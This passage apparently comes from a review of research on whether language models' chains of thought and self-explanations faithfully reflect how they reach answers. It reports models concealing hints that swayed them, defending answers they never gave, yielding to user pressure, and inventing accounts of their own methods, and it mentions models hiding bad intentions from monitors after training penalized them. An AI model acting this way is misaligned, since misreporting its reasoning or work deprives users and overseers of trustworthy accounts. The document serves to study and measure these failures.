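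An answer fixed early doesn't necessarily make the reasoning false. A model might weigh two facts while it reads the question, decide, and then write down the same two facts. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, say that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, though they see no strong reason to expect it. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that unfaithful reasoning was more common when the model started with a weak belief about the answer, whereas answers that stayed the same with and without reasoning mostly went with strong beliefs.

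### The hint test

The usual way to catch a rationalization is to give the model a reason for its answer that has nothing to do with the subject:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question plainly, and record the reasoning and the answer.
2. Pick a rival answer at random from the other options.
3. Ask again with a hint to the rival, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
4. Record whether the model switches to the rival.
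5. If it does, record whether the new reasoning supports the rival coherently, and whether it mentions the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran a test of this form on three small models, scoring the switch and the mention but not the coherence. Besides the professor, they hid hints in metadata and in black squares that marked the "correct" option. In at least 80% of the switches, the reasoning did not mention the hint, and for metadata and black squares it almost never did. (They used a language model to detect mentions, and it agreed with their own labels 80% of the time.)

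A careful reader can still tell the two arguments apart if the one for the rival answer is visibly strained, so for discrimination, an argument's coherence matters more than whether it mentions the hint. A tester can measure this by removing the hint and showing both arguments to a judge, as with any other pair of explanations. Checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint tests whether the reader has been warned about what influenced the model.

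Models usually sample their answers, so the tester also needs to know how often the answer would have changed without a hint. Angdembay and colleagues collected math problems that Llama 3.1 8B had got wrong and then got right with a hint. In a single new attempt without the hint, the model solved 59% of them. Suppose a hint moves 40 of 100 answers to C, and repeating the question without it moves 10 to C. Then about 10 of the 40 switches probably had nothing to do with the hint, and omitting it from the reasoning was correct in those cases.

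### The first tests, in 2023

Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, biased models without stating a hint. Barez and colleagues report that the correct option was in the same position, such as B, in every worked example in the prompt. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position for the new question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed reasoning for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

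Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning instead of the question. They cut it off after each sentence and asked the 175-billion-parameter model for its answer at that point. For each task, they plotted how often the early answer matched the final one and measured the area above the curve. An area of 0 means the reasoning never changed the answer. The table shows five of their eight tasks.

| Task | Area above the curve | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
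| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 59% | 63% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time in algebra and less than 10% of the time in school science. Inserting a mistake into the reasoning and letting the model continue from there gave almost the same ranking of tasks. On LogiQA, the answers depended a good deal on the reasoning, even though it hardly made them more accurate.

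On most tasks, larger models' answers depended less on their written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues count this as less faithful reasoning, but it might only mean that more capable models need the written steps less.

### Reasoning models, and tests without hints

Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to write long chains of thought that improve their answers. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) gave such models the hint test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports rates below 20% from the same work, which probably refers to particular settings rather than either model's average.

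These rates are low, but they seem to be an improvement on ordinary models. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) compared reasoning models with seven ordinary ones, which rarely mentioned the hints that had swayed them. The reasoning models mentioned them more often, though how much more varied a lot by type of hint.

Some rationalizations are also easy to catch. In a case Barez and colleagues describe, a trigonometry problem came with a hint that the answer was 4. The model found that a cosine was 0.8, noted that 4/5 is also 0.8, and concluded that the result was 4. It didn't mention the hint, but anyone following the argument could have seen that it made no sense.

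*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints directly into the model's reasoning, such as a thought about avoiding any mention of Lincoln. With extreme hints, DeepSeek-R1 gave the expected answer 26.4% of the time, down from 99.7%, so the inserted reasoning clearly affected its answers. But the model disclosed this influence in only 5.1% of cases, or 35.3% when the inserted thought was plausible.

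Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models without hints in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X. The correct answers are opposite, so a model that answers "no" to both has argued for a wrong answer at least once. Gemini 2.5 Flash did this with a river in India and a salt flat in Argentina. It denied that the river was south of the salt flat in 198 of 200 responses, and in the one shown it correctly compared the hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly answered "no" in 126 of 200 responses. Here it argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

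A model's answers to a pair of questions counted as unfaithful only if its accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points over ten responses each, it leaned toward "yes" or "no" across the whole group of questions the pair came from, and the error was in the direction of that lean. GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on 0.04%, which is two pairs. These figures are useful for comparing models, but they don't estimate how much of a model's reasoning is rationalization, because the test misses any consistent bias that produces correct answers.

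Arcuschin and colleagues also acknowledge a less damning explanation. Reversing a question might change which facts the model recalls, and the model might then reason from those facts to a different answer. They think rationalization is more likely, partly because the models' internal activity already showed some of the bias before the reasoning began. Either way, the reasoning fails as evidence because it looked just as good for contradictory answers.

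Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking was unfaithful more often than its predecessor (on 1.84% of pairs, compared with 0.45%), although their accuracy was similar. Companies have since replaced all the models tested, so these rates are out of date. The reversed-question test is still worth running on any new model, because it requires no hint and no access to the model's internals.

### Answers fixed before the reasoning starts

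If a model settles on an answer before it starts reasoning, some trace of that answer should already be present. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such a trace in five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions, with 500 questions of each kind for fitting a probe and another 500 for testing it.

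To build a simple probe, the researchers recorded the model's activation at the last token of the prompt, averaged it over the questions that the model went on to answer "yes", and subtracted the average for "no". They then scored each new question by how closely its activation lined up with the resulting direction. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores above a randomly chosen "no" case, so guessing would give 0.5.

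A separate experiment on 50 correct responses per model and task replaced the reasoning with either an ellipsis or a subtly wrong version. The table gives the range of results across the five models.

| Task | AUC before any reasoning | Answers changed by an ellipsis | Answers changed by wrong reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judging social behavior | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
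| Plausibility of sports sentences | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On the first two tasks, the probes could predict the model's answer almost perfectly before it had written anything. Gemma 2 2B got only 77% of the anachronism questions right, but the probe predicted its answers, including the mistakes, with an AUC of 0.997, so it was probably not just detecting the correct answer. The probes were weakest on logical deduction, where reasoning generally improved accuracy most.

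These answers were not completely fixed, though. Deleting the reasoning about anachronisms rarely changed the answer, but misleading reasoning changed it more than half the time. The reasoning could therefore still influence answers that the models usually reached without it.

Cox and colleagues tested whether the direction affects the answer by adding it to the model's activity while the model wrote. This changed more answers than adding a random direction of the same size, though large random directions still changed about half the answers, as would be expected if they reduced the model to guessing. In one case, a model that had correctly answered a question about Lionel Messi asserted, once the tested direction was added, that he is a basketball player, and changed its answer to match.

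Such examples were not typical. The researchers had a language model classify the reasoning behind the altered answers, which were all wrong, and later rechecked a random sample of 200. The model had originally classified 47 of these responses as using false premises that did support the answer, 40 as having true premises but a conclusion that didn't follow, and 108 as having both faults. It had mistakenly passed the other 5 as sound. So fewer than a quarter gave a coherent argument for the wrong answer, and a reader who checked both the facts and the logic could have faulted nearly all 200.

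Cox and colleagues note that they kept steering the model while it wrote its final answer, so part of the effect may come from biasing that answer directly instead of changing an earlier decision. The results also may not carry over to reasoning models. On GPT-OSS 20B, the only reasoning model they tried, the probe did considerably worse on every task except anachronisms, and steering had almost no effect. They suspect that reasoning models rely more on the chain of thought to reach their answers.

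Probes can also be compared with a language model that reads the reasoning. In 2026 Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to predict whether a model would use a hint. According to the summary of their results in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), probes applied before the reasoning did as well as a language model that read all of it, and probes applied afterwards did better. If that holds up, the text added little to what probes could detect before the reasoning began, at least for that reader and for predicting hint use.

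### Wrong answers are the hard case

Tests with hints show that a model can rationalize, but an auditor usually wants to know whether it has done so in a particular response. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides labeled examples for studying this. Four models answered questions about logic, algebra, biology and common misconceptions, and two experts labeled each chain of thought as faithful or unfaithful. The experts worked independently, then discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve. Their final agreement was high, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) between 0.81 and 0.97.

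Nobody can observe the model's reasoning directly, so the experts looked for outward signs, such as skipped steps or one-sided explanations. They classed about 42% of the unfaithful cases as post-hoc reasoning and most of the others as steps with no real connection to the question or the answer. Because they relied on outward signs, they would probably label a flawless rationalization, like the derivation for option B, as faithful.

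Angdembay and colleagues tested detection methods against these labels, using 1,303 chains of thought from a later release of the data.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers | 281 | 233 | 45% |
| Correct answers | 682 | 107 | 14% |

Of the 340 unfaithful cases, 233 (69%) led to wrong answers. This share depends on the release, and the counts in the original paper by Shen and colleagues give 52%. Even in those counts, reasoning was unfaithful more often when the answer was wrong. Angdembay and colleagues admit that the experts may have known which answers were wrong and judged the reasoning behind them more harshly.

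Because of this link, a method can appear to detect unfaithful reasoning when it is only detecting mistakes. Labeling every wrong answer as unfaithful gives an AUC of about 0.70, higher than that of any automatic metric Angdembay and colleagues tried. Testing a metric separately on wrong and correct answers shows what it adds beyond detecting mistakes, and they did this for several metrics.

| Signal | AUC on wrong answers | AUC on correct answers |
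| --- | --- | --- |
| Step removal, used as intended | 0.470 | 0.333 |
| Instability of the answer between steps, reversed | 0.481 | 0.659 |
| Number of steps not supported by earlier text | 0.541 | 0.626 |
| Total number of steps | 0.547 | 0.622 |
| Language model as judge | 0.679 | 0.830 |

On wrong answers, no automatic metric was detectably better than guessing, though the confidence intervals reach up to about 0.6, so a modest effect is possible. On correct answers, some of the metrics worked moderately well. One of these checks whether earlier text supports each step, but much of its success came from length, and counting the steps did about as well.

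The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was given the question, the options and the model's response, but not the correct answer. It was the only method to score higher than the rule that wrong answers are unfaithful, with 0.782 against 0.703 on all the data. If the assumptions of signal detection hold, its scores correspond to a d′ of about 1.35 on correct answers and 0.66 on wrong ones, so it discriminated only about half as well when the model was wrong. On the 633 responses from two models used for the metrics in the table, the judge's score for wrong answers was slightly lower, at 0.635.

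These results come from one small 2024 judge model with one fixed prompt, and a current model might do much better. The drop is harder to dismiss, because it remained without the biology questions and within each subject. It is also a problem for auditors, who need help most when the model is wrong.

The model's internal activity may contain information that the judge misses. For wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a probe on this activity reached 0.67. The probe's scores were almost uncorrelated with the judge's, and combining the two worked modestly better than the judge alone. For Qwen 2.5 7B, a probe reached 0.70 on correct answers but did not detectably work on wrong ones. Probes trained on one group of answers failed on the other, so these results do not provide a general-purpose lie detector.

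### Why the step-removal score runs backwards

Step removal is a popular way to measure whether an answer depends on the reasoning. The tester deletes one step at a time and records how far the probability of the final answer moves:

score = (1/T) Σ |P(answer | all steps) − P(answer | all steps except step i)|

T is the number of steps, and a high score is supposed to mean faithful reasoning. But against the human labels, the score's AUC was 0.349, well below chance, which means unfaithful reasoning tended to score higher than faithful reasoning.

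Suppose a model can solve a problem and gives its answer a probability of 0.95. Deleting a step from its reasoning lowers the probability only to 0.90, because the model can fill in the gap, so the score (the drop in probability) is 0.05. Now suppose the model can't solve the problem and has written an argument for an answer it got from somewhere else, again with a probability of 0.95. Without one of the steps, the argument no longer supports the answer and the probability falls to 0.55. The score is then 0.40, which makes the rationalization look eight times as faithful as the genuine solution.

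Angdembay and colleagues propose this explanation, and the averages fit it. Among correct answers, faithful reasoning scored 0.230 and post-hoc reasoning 0.405. They found the same reversal on math problems where a hint had changed the answer, with AUCs of 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. The math result is weaker support than it looks, because the genuine solutions came from problems that the model had solved unaided and should be able to solve with a step or two missing.

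Lanham and colleagues interpret the same kind of evidence in the opposite way, taking an answer that stays the same when its reasoning is removed as a sign that the reasoning was post-hoc. Both interpretations can be right, because a model may be able to produce the answer without the reasoning even when the reasoning is sound. The score seems a reasonable measure of how much the answer depends on the text, but a tester should not use it as the standard for judging whether reasoning is faithful.

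### Rationales written on instruction

Natural rationalizations are hard to collect, so researchers often generate rationalizations by giving a model the answer and asking for reasoning that leads to it. Angdembay and colleagues tested whether these instructed rationales resemble natural ones. In seven models, a probe could tell instructed rationales from genuine solutions, in most cases by a comfortable margin. But such probes did no better than chance on the human-labeled data, with an average AUC of 0.431 on Llama's wrong answers.

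Probes trained on hint-induced answers did somewhat better. For Llama, they averaged 0.616 on wrong answers, while a control probe given only the questions did not transfer at all. For Qwen, hints on logic problems had a weak effect and hints on math problems were not useful. These results modestly support training on hint-induced examples, though there is fairly strong evidence against training on instructed ones. A detector that is very good at spotting rationales written on instruction may have learned to recognize the style of instructed writing.

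Telling a model not to reveal the answer doesn't stop its reasoning from depending on it. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, studied reasoning that a model writes after being shown the answer, which developers use to train other models. They measured how many of the answer's distinctive words appeared in the reasoning, and how much more predictable each word of the reasoning became to a model that could see the answer. Instructing the model not to reveal the answer until the end reduced the overlap in words but made the reasoning more predictable from the answer. They suggest that the model has to keep track of the answer in order to avoid it. Having the model first write an abstract outline, with entries such as "calculate the ratio" and no values, reduced both the overlap and the predictability.

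Checking a rationale for leaked words is therefore not enough, because the answer may have determined every step without appearing in the text.

### Unmentioned hints can act through the reasoning

Zaman and Srivastava think the hint test is too strict. A chain of thought compresses a huge computation into a few sentences and must omit some of it, so if it doesn't mention the hint, that may show only that the account is incomplete. They offer three kinds of evidence.

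Reasoning that fails the hint test can still pass other tests of faithfulness. One such test replaces the reasoning with an ellipsis and checks whether the answer changes. It changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. By another measure, which makes the model unlearn individual steps, at least half of the evaluable cases were faithful for one of the models. These results show that the reasoning had some effect on the answers. But the ellipsis test closely resembles step removal, and an answer can depend heavily on a rationalization, so passing the ellipsis test is weak evidence of faithfulness.

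They also sampled many responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor hint, this chance was close to 90% with 16 responses. The other two models stayed below 50%, and for the metadata and black squares hints, more samples made little difference. But most users read only one response, and a model that mentions the hint in just 13% of its responses would still reach about 90% with 16, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.89.

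The strongest evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of a hint's effect that passes through the written reasoning from the part that bypasses it. Zaman and Srivastava found that reasoning can carry some of a hint's effect without ever mentioning the hint. For example, the hint might lead the model to recall facts that favor answer C, which then lead it to choose C. In that case, the reasoning helped produce the answer and isn't merely a rationalization.

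This is a good objection to the claim that a chain of thought has nothing to do with the answer, but it doesn't make the reasoning good evidence that the answer is right. If a nudge toward C makes the model find good arguments for C, and a nudge toward A would have made it find good arguments for A, then a reader learns little from the arguments about which answer is right, however much the model relied on them.

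### When the task needs the reasoning

A model can't rationalize an answer it has no way of reaching, so its reasoning should be more informative on problems it can't solve without writing that reasoning out. According to *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026), the evaluation organization METR, in its 2025 report on GPT-5, and Schoen and colleagues hold a version of this view in which current chains of thought may be reliable only for tasks the model can't do without them. The results above mostly fit this view. Answers depended most on the reasoning in algebra, where the model did badly without it, and early probes were weakest on logical deduction. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, which inserts errors into the reasoning and measures whether the model's continuation follows them, also links the causal role of reasoning to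 task difficulty.

Liu and colleagues turned the idea into a score, which they call necessity. It compares the probability of the model's answer with its reasoning (p) and without any (q):

necessity = [log p − log q] / −[log p + log q]

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1 without reasoning, the score is 0.91, and if it falls only to 0.85, the score is 0.21. Near certainty, however, the score can be high even when the reasoning made almost no difference. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99, for example, gives 0.82. Testers should therefore report the two probabilities as well.

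The validation of the score used three kinds of puzzles that a small model solved 15% to 18% of the time without reasoning and more than 90% of the time with it. A model was then trained to write reasoning after the prompt had given it the answer, and necessity fell as expected. But the prompt still contained the answer when the probability without reasoning was measured, so the model only had to copy it. The test therefore confirms that the score responds to a known case, but not that it would detect a model that reached its answer by a less obvious route.

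The same example shows that a puzzle's difficulty isn't enough to establish that the model needed to reason. A puzzle that normally requires reasoning no longer requires it once the prompt contains a hint. A tester therefore has to measure whether the model could have reached the answer without reasoning, given everything in the prompt, including any hints, documents or earlier messages.

### Training for faithful explanations

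Ordinary training rewards correct answers, not honest explanations of them, so one remedy is to reward honest explanations. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). They inserted a word or a hint into a question and recorded whether the model's answer changed. They then rewarded the model if its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or omitted one that had not.

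A test should reward a model both for mentioning hints that affected its answer and for not mentioning hints that didn't. A model that mentioned every hint would get a perfect score on the usual hint test, but its mentions wouldn't show which hints had affected its answers. Cheah and colleagues therefore report the correlation between whether an insertion influences the answer and whether the model mentions it, which is zero for a model that always or never mentions the insertion.

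For hints, the correlation rose from near zero to 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen. With equal numbers of influential and harmless hints, a correlation of 0.66 could mean, for example, that the model mentions 83% of the influential ones and 17% of the others. That is a likelihood ratio of about 5, which would be a substantial improvement. For random words, the correlations were 0.536 and 0.404. (The paper gives exactly the same two figures for hints in another experiment, where models learned to answer "yes" or "no" about whether a hint had influenced them, so one pair may be a copying error.)

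Models trained only to detect influence in this way could detect it but still didn't mention it in their explanations. Detecting what affected an answer and reporting it seem to be separate skills, at least in these models.

The training carried over to new sets of questions but hardly to new kinds of influence. Llama trained on random words reached a correlation of only 0.178 on hints, and Qwen showed no such transfer. This is a serious limitation because developers can only train on influences they have thought of. Cheah and colleagues also didn't measure whether the models became worse at the tasks. They judged influence partly by the original model's answers, which may no longer match the trained model's, so some of the gain may not reflect more honest explanations.

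The explanations in this study came after the decision, so the method has not yet been shown to work on a chain of thought. Training directly on the chain of thought also carries a known risk. Liu and colleagues cite research from OpenAI in which penalizing a model for bad intentions in its reasoning led it to hide them and keep misbehaving. Rewarding a model for mentioning hints is different from penalizing it for bad thoughts, but both depend on what the text looks like. To find out whether the reward has made a model more honest, a tester would have to use influences that the training never included.

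## Swapping the answer and asking for a justification

A hint test changes a model's answer and then examines the reasoning for the new one. A more direct test leaves the answer alone and misinforms the chooser about it:

1. Ask for a choice between two options and record it.
2. Tell the chooser, calmly and in passing, that they picked the other option.
3. Ask why.
4. Record whether they object. If they don't, compare their justification with the ones they give for choices they really made.

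Anyone who answers the third step without objecting is justifying an answer they never gave. If nobody can distinguish that justification from one for an answer the person did give, even the justification for the real answer is poor evidence of what led to the choice.

### People who defend choices they did not make

Psychologists developed the test for people, building on *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which examined whether people can report why they do things. In one experiment, passers-by compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, according to *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026). Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had influenced them, according to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare.

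Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their choices by judging which causes would be plausible, not by remembering how they chose. Position is not a plausible reason to like a stocking, which would explain why people deny that it influenced them. On this view, people who name the real cause are right only incidentally, because that cause happens to be plausible. Language models sometimes make similar denials. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.2 correctly identified a cue in its prompt but denied that the cue had any effect, even though the model's choices had shifted.

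Position clearly affected the passers-by on average, but any one of them who denied it could have been right. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to show that a particular person's explanation was wrong. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

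Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% including those they reported only afterwards. They noticed slightly more when they had unlimited time to choose, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's *Digest* that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that people had noticed but been afraid to speak up. *Choice Blindness* (2006), a dissertation from Lund University, reports a similar effect in supermarket shoppers, who tasted jam and smelled tea and detected no more than a third of the swaps.

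Three raters who didn't know which photographs were swapped scored the reasons from 1 to 5 for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference between real and swapped choices. With roughly 300 reasons of each kind, a difference of a quarter of a point would probably have shown up, so this null result is stronger than most. But the content of the reasons sometimes revealed the swap. Some participants cited features that only the rejected face had, and others praised a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman. A reader who had seen both faces and knew the real choice could have spotted the mismatch when participants cited features of the rejected face.

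Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, call the method choice blindness and present it as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's work. The method contrasts only the answer a person gave with one they didn't give, since there is no correct answer about which face is more attractive. It also doesn't show that people's reasons for their real choices are false. Johansson and colleagues mention the suspicion that invented reasons might be the norm, but call that a radical reading of their results.

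### Fifty annotators and 200 swaps

In March 2026 Wu applied the method to the work annotators do for AI developers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators pick the better of two responses, and developers use the picks to train a reward model, which scores new responses. Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each person 20 pairs. On four of the pairs, the next page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that labeled it as their choice, and asked for a justification.

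In 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), the participant didn't object. One participant had chosen a response that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other response, which wrongly states that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". Justifications for swapped responses were about as long as those for responses participants had actually chosen, and took about as long to write.

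The 91% overstates how many people failed to notice the swaps. Eleven participants objected at least once, and nine others never objected but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Participants also had to rely on memory because the page didn't show the two responses side by side, and many of their preferences were probably weak, since they agreed with the data set's existing labels only 56% of the time. But for someone who reads the justifications later, it hardly matters whether the writer was fooled or just went along.

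Wu is mainly worried about the labels. In a separate experiment, reward models trained on deliberately swapped labels kept most of their accuracy while their scores became much less informative. Swapping 10% of the labels reduced accuracy by only 0.9 points, and the average gap in score between better and worse responses halved once between a sixth and a third of the labels were swapped. This is a useful warning about using accuracy as a check, but the annotation experiment doesn't show that labels go wrong in this way, because participants had already made their choices when their answers were swapped. Swapping the answers instead undermines the written justification, which a developer might otherwise use to verify a label.

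### Failing to notice and giving way

Wu also tested fifteen language models as judges of 200 pairs of responses. Each model chose a response and explained why. The next message falsely stated that the model had preferred the other response, and asked what made that one stronger. Nine models accepted at most 1.5% of the swaps, and the other six accepted between 4.1% and 33.0%. They were more likely to accept a swap when their first choice had differed from the human label. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 missed only one swap in 100. In that case, it had first called Response A "unhelpful and repetitive", and after the swap it called the same response "focused, clear, and relevant".

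The models did much better than the people, but their test was easier. A model's earlier choice and reasons stay in its input, as if Johansson's participants had kept a written record of every face they picked. To find out how much this helped, Wu repeated the test with a first turn that contained only the label of the chosen response. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted 51.7% of the swaps, up from 1.5%. The paper's abstract describes this as a general surge, but acceptance rose significantly in only four of the fifteen models. Six noticed almost every swap with or without their earlier reasons, and one did better without them. Wu concludes that some models detect the swap by matching it against their own earlier text. This seems right for DeepSeek-R1, which missed about half the swaps once its reasons were removed, even though its original label was still in its input.

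A closer equivalent of the card trick is to replace the model's answer in the transcript. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked a model to pick the even number out of two, replaced its answer with the wrong one, and let it answer again, sometimes with advice from a fictitious second model. The model changed 74.5% of the planted answers, compared with 8.8% of its own correct ones. So it did not simply repeat whatever the transcript attributed to it, but it kept about a quarter of the obviously wrong answers.

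A preference between two chat responses is much harder to check than an even number, and models tend to keep an answer they can see. When prompted for only a final answer to questions about the latitudes of cities, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. Planting the rival answer in the transcript and then asking the model why it chose that answer would be a stricter swap test than Wu's.

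Wu ran a separate condition to measure the effect of pressure. Here the user correctly reported the model's choice, but said that the other response was much better and asked the model to reconsider. The median model gave way 91.4% of the time. (This figure covers thirteen models, because a coding error had mixed the false report with the pressure for the other two.)

Accepting a calm swap and giving way under pressure are different failures. A model that accepts the swap fails to detect that the report is false. When a model gives way under pressure, the report is correct and the model abandons its choice anyway, as many of the models that corrected nearly every false report did. Giving way can be reasonable, since the better of two chat responses is partly a matter of taste and the user's opinion is some evidence. Either failure can leave the user with an argument for the response that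 the model had ranked lower. Because the failures differ, a tester should never combine the false report with disagreement, and should include Wu's control, which uses the same cheerful wording with the correct label.

### Choices and words that were never the model's

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested a case in which, unlike in the experiments so far, there was no real choice that the model could misreport. Two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, were given a list of ten numbered options and told to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The experimenter's software, not the model, wrote the "DONE", so the text up to that point was the same in every run.

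A language model's state depends only on the text it has processed, so its state before answering must have been the same whether it went on to name option 3 or option 7. When Shkolnikov asked which option the models had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten. The models recovered the secret choice in all 160 cases where the prompt stated it, so a memory failure doesn't explain the spread.

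Shkolnikov then used random sampling to pick an option, added it to the conversation and asked why the model had chosen it. The models' explanations changed to fit whichever option was picked. In a control, the prompt gave both a choice and a reason in advance (option 8, because it is even), and the models repeated that reason. The models could therefore report a reason given in the text, but they also gave one when there was no earlier choice to explain.

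This is a cleaner result than choice blindness, because a single state led to justifications for different options. Some of the explanations could still be partly true. A model might lean toward 7 because people often name it, and might say so. But no reason could explain why one run produced 7 and another 3, since the runs differed only by chance.

In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) had 19 open-weight models answer simple factual questions while software replaced every "the" in their answers with an unrelated word such as "scarf". Each model had to continue from the altered text. A jury of three language models then classified the replies. The models remarked that a word was out of place in between 1% and 46% of replies, depending on the model, but identified a substitution in fewer than 0.1% of replies overall.

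Replies that mentioned the odd word usually gave it an innocent cause. Gemma 3 27B wrote that it had been trying to be playful. When "rowboat" appeared in an answer about the days of the week, Qwen2.5-72B's reply included an apology and what it had meant to write instead. Another model's reply attributed the word to a typo in the user's question. The first two replies justify a word choice that the model never made.

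The rate of below 0.1% is weaker evidence against the models than it looks. Nobody asked them what had happened, and typos are a far more common cause of strange words than tampering. The software also kept replacing words while the models tried to comment on the replacements. Cetoli notes that all 19 models became less certain of the next few words after a substitution, and takes this to mean that they register the swap internally. But any odd word could have that effect, including one in somebody else's text. Putting the same words into the user's message would show whether the models react differently to changes in their own output.

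### Editing the justification

The test can also run in reverse, with the tester changing the justification and watching the answer. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* uses a version adapted from work by Madsen and colleagues in 2024:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The tester has the explanation edited as little as possible, so that it supports a different option.
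3. In a new session, the model answers the original question with the edited explanation in front of it.
4. If the answer moves to the new option, the original explanation counts as faithful. Otherwise it counts as unfaithful.

A pass shows that the model's answer can depend on an explanation it reads first, but not that the original explanation produced the original answer, because the model wrote that explanation afterwards. A model that changes its answer to match any argument will pass on every question, even if all its own explanations were made up. A pass may even be a bad sign for discrimination, since it means that changing a few words was enough to make a convincing case for the rival answer.

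Failing the test is just as ambiguous. Suppose a model answers that whales are mammals and gives the reason that they nurse their young. The explanation is then edited to conclude that whales are fish because they live in the sea. A model that has learned some biology will still answer "mammal", so the test marks its original explanation as unfaithful, even if nursing was the reason for its answer. Like the step-removal score, the test tends to penalize models that can answer correctly without the explanation.

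Two additions would make the result easier to interpret. One is a control in which the model sees only a statement that the rival answer is right, with no argument. If it changes its answer just as often, the content of the edited explanation made no difference. The other is to report separately how often the model follows edits toward correct answers and toward wrong ones. A model that follows 90% of edits toward correct answers and 85% of edits toward wrong ones is barely distinguishing good arguments from bad ones.

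*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* compares this editing test with LExT, another measure of faithfulness, which averages three scores, one of them from a similar test. The two measures disagreed on about half of the explanations. Some of the disagreement may come from the cutoff. The researchers counted only the top quarter of LExT scores as faithful, so if three quarters of the explanations passed the editing test, the measures would have to disagree on at least half. Using explanations that had passed the editing test as worked examples raised the models' accuracy by an average of only 0.9 points over a random selection.

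### Explanations that are equally good for wrong answers

Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, asked whether explanations get worse when the model is wrong. Entity resolution means deciding whether two database records, such as listings for a Nikon D850 and a Nikon D750, describe the same thing. Three language models made these decisions and explained them in two ways, by scoring how much each part of the records mattered and by proposing an edit to the records that would reverse the decision.

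The researchers compared these self-explanations with methods that derive explanations by altering the records and querying the model again. For edits to whole fields, such as a product's name, 63% to 81% of the models' proposed edits reversed the decision, compared with 82% to 100% for the other methods. One of those methods, CERTA, scored 100% throughout, as expected of a method that searches for changes that reverse the decision.

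The researchers also asked the models how they had calculated their importance scores. ChatGPT-5 usually described running LIME and gave formulas, although it had not done so. In several replies it acknowledged that the numbers were placeholders. Here too the model justified something that never happened, but this time nobody had given it false information.

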